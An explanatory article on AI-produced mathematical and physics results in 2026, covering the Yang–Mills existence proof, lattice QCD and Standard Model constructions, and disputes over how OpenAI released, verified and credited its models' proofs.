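The interaction weakens at short distances, but slowly, since halving g² requires squaring μ/Λ. David Gross, who chairs the committee that examined OpenAI's proof, discovered this weakening, called asymptotic freedom, with Frank Wilczek in 1973, at the same time as David Politzer. It occurs because gluons act on one another. In electromagnetism, short-lived pairs of charged particles partly hide a charge, so it looks stronger from close up. The gluon field instead spreads colour charge out, so a probe meets less of it as it gets closer.

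Asymptotic freedom makes the limit tractable because the interaction is weakest on the finest grids. The bell-curve approximation therefore works best on the grids with the most variables. In φ⁴ theory, the scalar theory that becomes free in the limit, the interaction strengthens at short distances, so the approximation gets worse on the finer grids, where it is needed.

But a slowly weakening interaction doesn't solve the whole problem, because errors from all the steps can accumulate. Halving the spacing adds about 0.097 to 1/g². If one counts the halvings from a distance of 1/Λ downwards, g² at the k-th halving is therefore about 10.4/k. Suppose each step left an error proportional to g⁴. The total would be proportional to

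1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds 1.65, however fine the grid. Errors proportional to g² would instead add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. So a proof has to compute the leading corrections exactly and can use cruder estimates only for the rest.

The formula breaks down at long distances, giving g² = 10.4 at μ = 2Λ and an infinite value at μ = Λ. The bell-curve approximation is useless at these distances, where physicists also expect confinement and the mass gap to arise. One can construct the theory in a small box without reaching such distances, but not in all of space.

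### Large fields

The approximation also requires U_P to be close to 1 on every square. *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (Witten, 2026) gives the typical deviation from 1 as order g, which becomes small near the continuum limit. But a fine grid has so many squares that U_P will not be close to 1 on some of them.

A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose every U in an SU(3) field equals 1, and we change one link by turning two of the three colours through 90 degrees in opposite directions. This affects six squares and adds 4/g² to the action for each, so a given link is in this state with probability about e^(−24/g²). In a box of side 1/Λ with a million points along each side, g² is 0.52 and this probability is about 10^(−20), but the box contains 4 × 10^24 links, so we should expect tens of thousands of such defects. On a finer grid,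 g² is smaller and each defect is less likely, but the total number of defects increases because the number of links grows like e^(28.7/g²), which is faster than the probability falls.

Bałaban dealt with this by dividing each grid into regions where the field is small and regions where it is large, meaning that it exceeds g times a power of ln(1/g). The chance of a large field at a given place is then smaller than any fixed power of g, which is small enough to control the sum over all possible shapes and positions of the large-field regions. The bell-curve approximation works everywhere else.

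Keeping track of the regions is hard because they change at every step and affect their surroundings. One then has to rewrite the sum over all arrangements of regions as a correction to the action, so that the next step can start from an action of the same general form. Bałaban's papers on this are long and notoriously difficult. Starting in 2011, the mathematical physicist Jonathan Dimock published a series of papers explaining the method in the much simpler setting of φ⁴ theory in three dimensions.

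### How far Bałaban got

Bałaban proved ultraviolet stability for pure Yang–Mills theory in three dimensions in 1985. Roughly, this means that the constant Z, divided by a known factor, stays between two bounds that depend on the size of the box but not on the grid spacing. nLab's *Tadeusz Bałaban* lists his next papers, from 1987 and 1988, which treat small fields in four dimensions and calculate how g changes there. The work on large fields followed, and *A PDE approach to the 2D Yang-Mills measure* (2026) cites the 1989 part of it alongside the three-dimensional theorem.

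Stability prevents the theory from blowing up as the grid gets finer, but it doesn't guarantee a limiting theory, because a bounded sequence such as 1, −1, 1, −1, … can have no limit. Bounds on Z also give little information about the averages of particular observables, which are what a quantum field theory consists of. Four decades after Bałaban's stability theorem, nobody had yet constructed the three-dimensional theory.

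In 1993 Jacques Magnen, Vincent Rivasseau and Roland Sénéor laid the basis for a rival approach, which constructs the correlations of SU(2) theory in four dimensions without a grid. Their method temporarily broke gauge symmetry and then restored it. It worked only over a limited range of distances, so it did not give a theory in all of space either.

In a March 2026 paper on formalising the free field, Michael Douglas and colleagues reviewed the status of the problem and wrote that the theory of the strong force rested on physical evidence, approximation methods and lattice simulations. Douglas later joined the committee that checked OpenAI's proof.

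### From a stable grid to a quantum theory

OpenAI's proof completes the passage from grids to a theory in several further steps, which any construction of this type needs in some form.

The averages have to converge as the grid spacing shrinks to zero. To show this, one compares a grid with another of half the spacing, choosing g on each so that the interaction has the same strength at some fixed distance. After one extra averaging step on the finer grid, its action is almost the same as the coarser grid's. The averages converge if their remaining differences have a finite sum over all the halvings.

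The squared field strength at a point is a local observable whose average grows without bound as the grid spacing a shrinks, roughly like 1/a⁴ for a field of fixed normalisation. One therefore subtracts this average and studies how the fluctuations at different points are correlated.

The limit must then satisfy the axioms. Reflection positivity, which gives the theory a space of states and non-negative energies, is the easiest to carry over. Osterwalder and Seiler proved in 1978 that Wilson's action satisfies it at every spacing, and a limit of non-negative numbers is non-negative. Full rotational symmetry is harder, because a grid is symmetric only under quarter turns. The proof has to show that the limit does not depend on the grid's directions. It also has to bound the field's fluctuations well enough to permit the return from imaginary to real time.

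Even a box whose opposite sides are joined has preferred directions, so full rotational symmetry requires an infinite volume. But the weak-coupling estimates fail as the box grows past 1/Λ. One way around this is to use chessboard estimates, which follow from reflection positivity. They bound the average of a local quantity using a ratio of two integrals over the whole box, one of which has a copy of that quantity in every cell. Taking the appropriate root removes the dependence on the number of cells, so stability bounds can be enough to control the average in a box of any size. A sequence of ever larger boxes then has at least one limit, although without a mass gap it is harder to show that there is only one, or that it has a single vacuum.

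The last task is to show that the limit is Yang–Mills theory. At very short distances r, the gluons of SU(3) behave almost like eight independent kinds of photon, and the correlation of the squared field strength at two points falls like 1/r⁸. Eight copies of free electromagnetism give the same power of r. Yang–Mills theory differs by slowly varying corrections that depend on ln(1/(rΛ)) and come from the gluons' interaction, so a theorem that left them out could also hold for a free theory. The committee devised its stronger tests for this task.

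### What the theorem covers

The theorem that the committee checked concerns the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions and leaves the mass gap open. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues described their task as checking that the theorem's definitions match the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Neither that statement nor the one of 25 November specifies the gauge groups, volume, axioms or observables. The formal theorem must specify them, because Lean can't check a statement with undefined parts.

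These choices determine how much an "existence" proof achieves. The table compares a modest theorem of this type with the Clay problem's requirements.

| | A modest theorem | The Clay problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge groups | One group, such as SU(2) | Every compact simple group |
| Volume | A periodic box | All of four-dimensional space |
| Axioms | Reflection positivity and the box's own symmetries | The Wightman axioms or stronger ones |
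| Observables | Averages around closed loops | Local fields with the right short-distance behaviour |
| Mass gap | None | A positive gap |

To complete the existence half of the Clay problem, OpenAI's theorem must meet every requirement in the right-hand column except the last. The committee's conclusion that the theory is Yang–Mills theory supports the entry on short-distance behaviour, but does not by itself settle whether the theorem covers all the groups or an infinite volume.

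The theorem doesn't prove a mass gap, so it doesn't show that the force has a short range, but it provides a definite object for later theorems about such questions.

### Adding quarks

QCD adds quark fields at the points of the grid. Integrating over the quarks first multiplies the weight of each gluon field by the determinant of a matrix for each type of quark. With four spin components and three colours at each point, this matrix has 120,000 rows on the grid with ten points per side.

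This determinant makes the averaging steps harder. Wilson's action is a sum over small squares, but the determinant depends on all the links at once. A proof has to show that distant links affect one another only weakly, which is harder for light quarks than for heavy ones. The determinant can also be negative on a grid, and then the weights are no longer probabilities.

Quarks weaken asymptotic freedom but don't destroy it. With n types of quark, the formula becomes

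1/g² = ((11N − 2n)/24π²) · ln(μ/Λ).

For SU(3), including the six known types of quark lowers 11N − 2n from 33 to 21. If we treat all six as light, g² at μ/Λ = 1000 rises from 1.04 to 1.63. The interaction would still weaken at short distances with 16 types of quark, but not with 17.

Putting quarks on a grid also produces extra particles, a problem physicists call doubling. On the grid, the difference (ψ(x + a) − ψ(x − a))/2a replaces the derivative of a field ψ. For a wave of momentum p, it is proportional to sin(ap)/a, which is zero at p = 0, as it should be, but also at p = π/a, where the wave changes sign from each point to the next. This second zero behaves like an additional particle. Each of the four dimensions has two zeros, so a single quark becomes 2⁴ = 16.

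Wilson solved this by adding a term proportional to (1 − cos(ap))/a in each direction. It is zero at p = 0 and gives the 15 unwanted particles masses of at least 2/a, which tend to infinity as the grid gets finer. The term mixes left-handed and right-handed quarks, which differ in how their spin is oriented relative to their motion. QCD permits this because the strong force acts on both the same way.

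If OpenAI's informal QCD proof is correct, it matters more to physics than the result for pure Yang–Mills theory, because the real strong force includes quarks. But proving that QCD exists would not prove that it confines quarks or breaks chiral symmetry, just as the pure Yang–Mills theorem doesn't prove a mass gap.

### Why the Standard Model needs a completion

The Standard Model combines QCD with the electromagnetic and weak forces and the Higgs field. It is extremely accurate at distances experiments can reach, but physicists don't expect it to have an interacting continuum limit, because one of its parts, the hypercharge force, becomes stronger at short distances. This force has the gauge group U(1), so its carriers don't act on one another and can't produce asymptotic freedom.

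Extrapolated from its measured strength with the lowest-order formula, the hypercharge interaction becomes infinite at around 10^41 billion electronvolts. The formula becomes unreliable before that point, so this does not prove that the interaction becomes infinite. The problem has no effect on experiments because gravity should matter at a far lower energy, about 10^19 billion electronvolts. The Higgs field raises a similar concern because it acts on itself through a φ⁴ term, and φ⁴ theory on its own becomes non-interacting in the continuum limit.

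One way to avoid this problem is to embed the Standard Model in a larger theory that behaves better at short distances. Grand unified theories do this by combining the Standard Model's three gauge groups into one. The simplest uses SU(5) and puts each family of quarks and leptons into a set of ten particles and a set of five. Hypercharge is then part of a larger force whose carriers interact with one another. With three families and the usual Higgs fields, this force is asymptotically free.

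A grand unified theory usually needs Higgs fields to separate the three Standard Model forces at low energies. The interactions of these fields, like the force itself, have to weaken at short distances, and this happens only with carefully chosen sets of particles. SU(5) with its usual Higgs fields is not known to have this property, so the choice of theory is an important part of any existence claim.

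OpenAI also announced a result of this kind, which a DoNews column on the company's post calls a grand unified theory that can describe the Standard Model at extremely small scales. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* refers to "completions of the Standard Model", in the plural, and treats pure Yang–Mills theory as a subproblem. A completion agrees with the Standard Model at ordinary energies but remains defined at arbitrarily short distances.

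Such a theorem would show that a consistent theory with the right fields is possible, but not that the theory describes nature. Grand unified theories, for instance, usually predict that protons decay, and physicists have looked for this decay without finding it.

### A lattice definition of the Standard Model

A separate project works toward defining the Standard Model on a grid that is left in place. In OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, a guest post of 15 November, the physicist Nathaniel Craig describes the work behind an October preprint, which he did with GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's released models. Craig had a strategy but couldn't prove that it worked in every case, and Astra took the lead on the detailed proof, according to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026).

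The obstacle is again doubling. The weak force acts on left-handed particles but not on right-handed ones, so Wilson's remedy, which mixes the two, would break its gauge symmetry. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) starts from overlap fermions, a more elaborate remedy by Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger that removes the extra particles and keeps an exact distinction between left and right at any spacing. With overlap fermions, however, the set of fields that count as left-handed depends on the gauge field.

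This leaves the integral over left-handed fields undetermined up to a phase, a separate angle for each gauge field. The angles have to vary smoothly, depend very little on distant links, and agree for gauge fields that describe the same physical situation. If one changes the gauge field gradually and returns to the starting point, the angle must also come back to its original value. Martin Lüscher had solved this for theories like electromagnetism, under a condition on the particles' charges: their cubes have to add up to zero. In the Standard Model, the cubes of the hypercharges in one family do so:

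1/36 − 8/9 + 1/9 − 1/4 + 1 = 0.

The other forces bring further conditions, which the Standard Model also satisfies, but Lüscher's construction does not carry over to them directly.

Craig considers only gauge fields for which every U_P is close to 1. For such a field, one can construct a smooth field that fills the gaps between the links, then use it to compute links on finer grids, for example with a third and a ninth of the original spacing. Craig compares the left-handed fields at successive spacings and shows that the differences shrink fast enough for their sum to determine a consistent phase. Craig starts with one family in SU(5), then restricts the result to the Standard Model. Four versions of the Standard Model's gauge group are consistent with experiments, and the construction covers all of them.

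Witten credits Craig with finally overcoming the difficulties and offers a shorter construction, which the physicist Hsu found independently. It uses the same smooth field but couples it directly to continuous left-handed particles, whose integral already has a well-defined formula. This avoids doubling because no particles are on the grid, and it works for any gauge group and any set of particles that meets the consistency conditions. A computer could evaluate the result in principle, but the usual simulations would fail because they choose fields at random according to positive weights, and the weights here have phases.

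Craig defines the Standard Model on a grid with fixed, non-zero spacing and leaves open whether it has an interacting continuum limit. OpenAI's existence proofs remove the grid, but only for pure Yang–Mills theory, QCD and a larger theory that contains the Standard Model's fields. The Standard Model probably has no interacting continuum limit of its own, so a definition on an extremely fine grid may be the most anyone can obtain without adding new particles or forces.

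### Formal proofs and open assessments

By early December, the committee had reported on a formal proof for only one of OpenAI's physics results, pure Yang–Mills theory. Antipov reports that the committee published a positive assessment of the construction on 10 November, along with several unresolved questions.

| Result | Formal proof | Assessment by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Yang–Mills theory exists | Yes | Positive |
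| QCD exists | None that the committee's statements identify | None published |
| The grand unified theory exists | None that the committee's statements identify | None published |

Douglas and colleagues released the rest of OpenAI's material on 25 November, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems they knew of. Lausson (2026), in *Un théorème « un peu trop faible » au départ*, still described the material as unassessed on 7 December.

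The formal proof matters more here than it would for a short argument. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reports that the material that was to follow the Lean version is 1,147 pages long. In their March paper, Douglas and colleagues estimate that formalisation has historically taken about a week per textbook page, so a text of that length would take 22 years. They also found that the long algebraic calculations common in theoretical physics are especially hard to formalise, and a construction that follows the action through every averaging step contains many of them. Where QCD and the grand unified theory lack a matching Lean theorem, readers have to check such calculations by hand.

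## Three ways of handing the results to researchers

On 26 October, OpenAI changed how it published results because mathematicians had objected to its earlier releases. In August, Howlett reported complaints about ten AI-generated results that OpenAI had released over a single weekend (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). Bigger disputes followed in September and October. In its 26 October post, OpenAI said its release process was still evolving "in response to feedback from the associated academic communities".

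### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid with internal friction flows. The Clay problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where an infinitely small part of the fluid begins to move infinitely fast. One way to settle it is to find a smooth external force that makes the fluid develop one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces this approach to Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

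Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa build a flow from infinitely many layers, each of which solves the equations without a singularity. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. The same thing happens in the sum

sin(4x)/2 + sin(16x)/4 + sin(64x)/8 + …

Every term is smooth, and the terms get smaller, so the sum is finite. But the steepest slopes of the terms are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the sum has no well-defined slope anywhere. By 2023 the two mathematicians had produced singularities for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but they used a rough force, and the Clay problem requires a smooth one.

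Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found a smooth force for the Euler equations in August 2026. They worked together privately and used several companies' AI models, including OpenAI's. They had a Lean-checked proof by 22 August but wanted time to rewrite it, because Buckmaster considered the first AI-generated version "the most horrendous I have ever read". OpenAI heard about their progress before they had finished. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on the remaining ones. Buckmaster and Alpöge rushed out their results just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about twelve hours later.

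Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it had learned about from his work with Alpöge, Axios reports. He also asked whether their private material in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a part. OpenAI's proof used a smooth force, and he knew of almost nobody else trying that approach. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. But Buckmaster stressed that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether the company had used his data, and was not accusing anyone.

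OpenAI denied accessing either man's user data in its work on the proof. It could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that rumours about Anthropic had prompted the effort, but wrote that the two approaches "appear to be different". The company conceded priority for the Euler result to Buckmaster and Alpöge, but claimed priority for Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine found that the people involved gave different accounts of their conversations.

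Outsiders can't tell whether the private drafts influenced the model. But both sides accept that OpenAI heard other people were close to a major result and responded with computing power that no mathematics department could match, which is troubling enough for anyone working on a hard problem. Quanta Magazine reports that nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on OpenAI's own Euler result, or some 5,000 agent-hours. Navier–Stokes took 880,000 agent-hours, about 176 times as many, and Bubeck put the cost at several million dollars.

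The argument between the two teams also drew attention away from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose method both teams had used. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. Buckmaster wrote in his own announcement that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 29 September, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI maths release*, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) asked AI companies to stop testing hard mathematical problems on private models. The group, a panel of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, also wanted the companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. Otherwise, it warned, there was a risk of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".

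A week later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, the same one that had produced the Navier–Stokes proof. The company said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice, and it partly met the second request. It gave the average computing time per result and told reporters that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. It also identified two results that had not followed the standard procedure: a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up a person had edited for readability, and a special case of the Hodge conjecture. But the release clearly went against AGMAI's first request. The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" of the work.

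The first withdrawals came the next day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) describes a sign error that undermined an argument and a construction in one paper. Two other papers depended on the faulty work, so OpenAI withdrew all three, leaving 719 manuscripts.

Three out of 722 is a very small share, and OpenAI acted quickly. The way the error spread is more worrying than the number. A manuscript with no mistake of its own can still fail because it relies on a faulty result from another, and a careful reader of that manuscript alone would miss the error. A complete Lean proof catches this, but more than half of the results didn't have one.

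Mathematicians also could not read everything in a reasonable time. At one week per manuscript, one reader would need nearly fourteen years to read the remaining 719. Specialists would start with their own subjects, and some manuscripts might go unread for a long time.

### Raw data and shepherds

The plan of 26 October was meant to address both problems. The outside shepherds would organise groups of researchers to "convert" the raw data in the manuscripts into scientific understanding. The shepherds recommended three routes to publication.

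| Result | Route | From formal proof to full release |
|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing | Publish at once, with no organised group | 7 days |
| ETH is false | Publish at once, with a group to explain the proof | 9 days |
| Quantum field theories exist | Give the material to a group that decides when to release it | 40 days |

The last figure is the time from the Lean proof for pure Yang–Mills theory on 16 October to the physics committee's release of its remaining material on 25 November.

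OpenAI released the local smoothing result in the simplest way. Any harmonic analyst could download the proof on the first day, and nobody had a special responsibility to explain it. This put analysts outside OpenAI on an equal footing, but readers had to find one another. For ETH, the company published the same kinds of files and brought in a group of well-known experts to organise the discussion.

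*OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the physicists instead decided "to hold off on releasing the AI-produced artifacts" and write up the work themselves. There is a reasonable case for waiting in a subject where even stating the theorem correctly is hard, because it gives experts time to find a weak definition before thousands of people repeat the claim. The drawback is that everyone else has to take the claim on trust in the meantime.

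Withholding a result also works only if nobody else has it. Anthropic published its own disproof of ETH within hours of OpenAI's announcement. If the computer scientists had advised OpenAI to keep its manuscript private for a few weeks, the delay would have protected nothing, because the field would have studied Anthropic's proof instead. As more companies build models this strong, a group of shepherds will have less control over when a result becomes public.

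### The group for the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Few people are more closely connected to ETH than the three OpenAI found: Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams. None of them had an obvious reason to be lenient, since the result refuted a hypothesis that Impagliazzo and Paturi had introduced and achieved what Williams had tried and failed to do.

They accepted no payment and signed no confidentiality agreements, so they were free to criticise OpenAI in public. Impagliazzo did, calling the first version of the proof unreadable. A rewritten version replaced it before the release. The public manuscript is dated 25 October, the day before the announcement and nine days after the model produced its informal proof, so the rewriting must have been quick.

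Buckmaster and Alpöge had the same difficulty with their Euler proof. In both cases a model had produced a proof that checked in Lean but that experts could hardly follow. Such a proof establishes that a theorem is true, but mathematicians learn very little from it. If the experts had seen the ETH manuscript only when everyone else did, the unreadable version might have been the one made public. This is the best argument for consulting a few people in advance, which required keeping the results private for only days.

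The three computer scientists also set two conditions for taking part. The data had to be open, so that everyone could study the result on equal terms, and there had to be a funded meeting where the field could discuss it. After the release, the three would have no exclusive material, so anyone who disagreed with their reading of the proof could check it against the same files.

They had good reason to insist in their open letter that taking part was not certification, because people could easily mistake three famous names beside a company's announcement for an endorsement. Even Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that OpenAI would work with the three "to verify and study the proof".

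Two days after the announcement, without waiting for the group's verdict or checking the proof himself, Fortnow considered it "safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast". Two companies' proofs and two simpler expositions were already public, so an endorsement from the group would have added little.

News coverage presented the group as more of a judge than it had agreed to be. On 27 October, Popular AI accurately reported that independent examination was still under way. Eleven days later, the headline *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still made the outcome sound open, but no formal ruling was due. Szeider had made the most useful independent check the day after the announcement, confirming that OpenAI's Lean statement expressed the intended theorem. Lean had already checked the proof of that statement, so little doubt remained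 about the disproof.

The group planned to study the proof in an online review and then meet in 2027. By early December, with the meeting still months away, researchers elsewhere had been working from the public files for five weeks. They had already simplified the proof and begun to rebuild the lower bounds that depended on ETH. The group's insistence on open data made this work possible, and so far it has probably helped the field more than the group's own activities.

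The meeting is still useful, because the quick papers mostly dealt with simpler proofs and immediate consequences. It remains hard to tell whether the interpolation method and Anthropic's octonion construction are two views of one idea, or whether either could give an algorithm fast enough to threaten the replacements for ETH. Questions like these benefit from a week of in-person discussion among the right people.

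### The money

OpenAI promised on 6 October to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on results produced by AI. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a major private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians cope with the rapid rise of AI in their field. The foundation chooses which proposals to support, and the grants are meant to help researchers assess AI-assisted results and develop standards for reviewing them.

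The headline sum includes both money and resources from the three partners, according to EconoTimes, and the two companies will give grant holders AI tools and computing time. OpenAI's share is $5 million. The announcements don't include separate figures for Anthropic and the foundation.

Five million dollars is roughly what OpenAI spent on computing for the Navier–Stokes proof alone, if Bubeck's estimate of several million is right. The funding is larger relative to the October collection. Spending the whole $15 million on checking its 719 manuscripts would provide about $21,000 for each, at least twenty times what Leech and colleagues estimate each result cost to produce. But the money has to cover much more than that collection, including the workshops and whatever the models produce next.

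Having the foundation choose the recipients is a sensible safeguard, because OpenAI can't direct the money to friendly reviewers. The arrangement still isn't fully independent, because mathematicians who want to study AI-generated proofs will often depend on funds, software and computing time from the companies whose claims they are assessing.

On 16 November, OpenAI also announced free ChatGPT for up to 200,000 researchers in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. The next round was to provide 50,000 grants, first come, first served. Each would cover one researcher and up to two collaborators, so the round could reach 150,000 people. By default, OpenAI won't train its models on data that people share through the programme.

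That default matters after the Navier–Stokes dispute. Axios notes that people with ordinary personal accounts have to opt out if they don't want OpenAI to train on their conversations. A mathematician with an unpublished idea may not think to do this in time. The new programme removes that risk, but it would not have prevented the rest of the dispute, because OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumour, which can spread without anyone looking at user data.

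### Who gets the credit

OpenAI says it does not "seek academic credit for the discoveries produced by our internal models". It had already decided not to claim the $1 million prize for Navier–Stokes, and presented that proof as evidence of how quickly its systems were improving. Giving up authorship is easier for the company, which gains from a famous theorem in other ways, than for a mathematician looking for a job, who usually needs the credit.

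Giving up academic credit also leaves open who should receive it. The people who turn a model's output into a readable paper deserve credit for the explanation, but they didn't find the proof. Earlier researchers may have supplied the main ideas, and they depend on proper citations in the manuscript for their credit. One of the physics committee's complaints was that OpenAI's material lacked such citations.

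OpenAI had already tried something like the physics route during the Navier–Stokes dispute. According to Buckmaster, it proposed on 6 September that he alone write the paper on the result and acknowledge that an internal OpenAI model had resolved the problem. He declined the offer, which would have given him the prestige of presenting a proof he had not seen and left out Alpöge, his partner on the Euler work. The October plan was better because it asked groups to explain the results and kept the model's role clear.

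### Choosing the experts

Under the new plan, OpenAI still decides whom to approach first. The company admits that this choice "creates asymmetry of information". Pearl compares OpenAI, under an extreme version of the plan, to the tyrant in *Mad Max: Fury Road* who doles out water to thirsty subjects. The comparison is unkind, but a field's experts do depend on OpenAI, since they can't study a result until the company shares it. Those who hear of it early can start on follow-up papers before their rivals know that it exists.

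How much this matters depends mainly on the length of the head start. It was at most ten days for ETH and eight for local smoothing, measured from the informal proofs, and probably less, because OpenAI approached the experts only after it also had formal proofs. An author's colleagues often get a similar head start from seeing a draft. The head start on the physics material lasted weeks, so the objection there is much stronger.

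OpenAI could have avoided choosing experts by publishing everything at once, as it did on 6 October. But that release had its own problems, and the people best placed to spot a mistake in a field are often easy to identify. It would be fairer to let a learned society or a body such as AGMAI name the experts, while OpenAI kept control of the timing.

### Secrecy about the models

AGMAI's first request, that companies stop testing hard problems on private models, has had no visible effect. Within three weeks, internal models at both OpenAI and Anthropic had disproved ETH. OpenAI has replied to such complaints that it is working to release its model responsibly. That may be a good reason to delay releasing a powerful model, since the same abilities could help people do harm, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needs to use the model on other people's open problems before those people can use it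 themselves.

Free ChatGPT accounts may help researchers do better work, but they don't close the gap between them and OpenAI either, because the company keeps its strongest models to itself.

AGMAI's second request, for prompts, time and cost, would be easier to meet. Anthropic's statement on how its model disproved ETH shows that a company can disclose more than OpenAI did on 26 October without releasing the model.

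OpenAI's own comparison with raw data strengthens the case for disclosure. Physicists who publish measurements are expected to describe the instrument, because nobody can interpret the numbers without knowing how it works. Readers can check a proof without a description of the system that produced it, but mathematicians need one to judge which problems are still sensible thesis topics for students.

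### The burden on academics

The job of understanding the output falls to people who already have other work. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams took it on without pay, and the physicists took on more than a thousand pages. Universities pay most of these people's salaries, so the public is covering part of the cost of making sense of a company's results.

One reply is that nobody has to take part. Researchers read new proofs because they want to know why a theorem is true, and many would have been glad to get a disproof of ETH from any source. This reply is convincing for a handful of famous problems, but less so for hundreds of lesser results, where a specialist may feel obliged to read a long AI-generated manuscript just to learn whether a current project is still worth finishing.

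AI can take over some of the work. Lean removes much of the line-by-line checking, and Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT while writing their shorter proof. But the unreadable first version of the ETH manuscript suggests that the model that finds a proof doesn't necessarily explain it well. OpenAI could reduce the burden considerably by using more of its computing power to improve the exposition before it publishes, and by releasing fewer results at a time. It released far fewer on 26 October, and the ETH experts, at least, received a readable version.

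## The physics committee's check and the dispute over withheld proofs

OpenAI let a committee of five physicists decide when anyone else could see its proofs about quantum field theories. The committee kept some of the material private for a month after the announcement. By the end, its members no longer thought that a group like theirs should make its own rules about withholding results.

### The five physicists

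OpenAI first approached David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering asymptotic freedom. 4gravitons reports that Gross then chose the rest of the team.

Arthur Jaffe wrote the official description of the Clay problem with Edward Witten, and helped construct the first interacting quantum field theories in the 1970s. In the 1980s he also worked with Bałaban and John Imbrie on a simpler gauge theory with a Higgs field, so he knew the method behind OpenAI's construction first-hand. Michael Douglas has followed progress on the problem for twenty years and was one of the four people who formalised the free field in Lean in March 2026.

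Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov have no direct connection to the existence problem, as 4gravitons points out. But both are well known for work on related gauge theories, especially supersymmetric ones, in which extra symmetry allows exact calculations.

The committee is well qualified to judge whether a theorem is about the right theory, but less suited to checking hundreds of pages of estimates line by line, which few people can do for arguments of Bałaban's type. The members wrote on 25 November that they would recruit more experts.

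4gravitons thinks OpenAI chose Gross to get the approval of someone most theoretical physicists regard as a pillar of their field. That may well have been a motive, but the committee published criticisms of OpenAI's material along with its positive result.

### Four statements in a month

The committee issued its first statement in late October. The members said that OpenAI had brought them an important claim and that they thought they had a responsibility to check it before distributing it. They later added that they had "neither expected nor solicited" the claim.

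On 3 November Douglas and colleagues reported that they were concentrating on the Lean proof for pure Yang–Mills theory. They were comparing the definitions in the Lean file with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use, and the Lean file with the informal proof. Both comparisons are necessary. If the informal proof constructed Yang–Mills theory while the Lean file constructed something simpler, each could be free of mistakes, but the computer's check would not support the informal proof.

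The committee hoped to release the Lean proof the following week. Lausson reported on 5 November that the longer text, of 1,147 pages, would have to wait. The committee attached a list of its rules and procedures to the statement. It promised in the statement itself to announce any release of AI-generated material a full day in advance. This notice prevents people who happen to be watching the right web page from getting a head start.

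The third statement is almost certainly the assessment that Antipov dates to 10 November, fifteen days after OpenAI's announcement and in the week the committee had promised. It was positive about the construction but left several questions unresolved.

On 25 November Douglas and colleagues summarised that check and released "all the remaining OpenAI material in our possession". The word "remaining" implies they had already released some of it, presumably the Lean proof for pure Yang–Mills theory. They posted the files on GitHub as they had received them, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems they knew of. They promised to release any further material they received.

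The committee was responsible for only part of the wait. OpenAI's model finished the informal Yang–Mills proof on 9 September, 77 days before the full release, and OpenAI announced nothing for the first 47 of those days.

### A theorem that fits more than one theory

A construction can have more properties than are stated in the theorem about it. Suppose someone claims to have constructed the square root of 2, but proves only that there is a positive number whose square lies between 1.9 and 2.1. The proof may use √2, but 1.4 would also satisfy the theorem. A stronger test would require the square to be exactly 2. If the number used in the proof passes, the construction was correct and only the theorem was too weak.

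The committee found that OpenAI's formal theorem didn't establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

Its summary of 25 November gives neither the missing property nor the tests. Such tests would have to rule out other theories, since these can satisfy the usual axioms and even come from the same lattice formula. Wilson's formula has several possible continuum limits, depending on how one adjusts the interaction strength g as the grid spacing a shrinks. Physicists expect the following for SU(3), where Λ is the energy near which the interaction becomes strong.

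| Choice of 1/g² as a shrinks | What remains at a fixed distance |
|---|---|
| A small constant | No correlation between different points |
| 0.139 · ln(1/(aΛ)) | Yang–Mills theory |
| 0.279 · ln(1/(aΛ)) | Free gluons that never interact |

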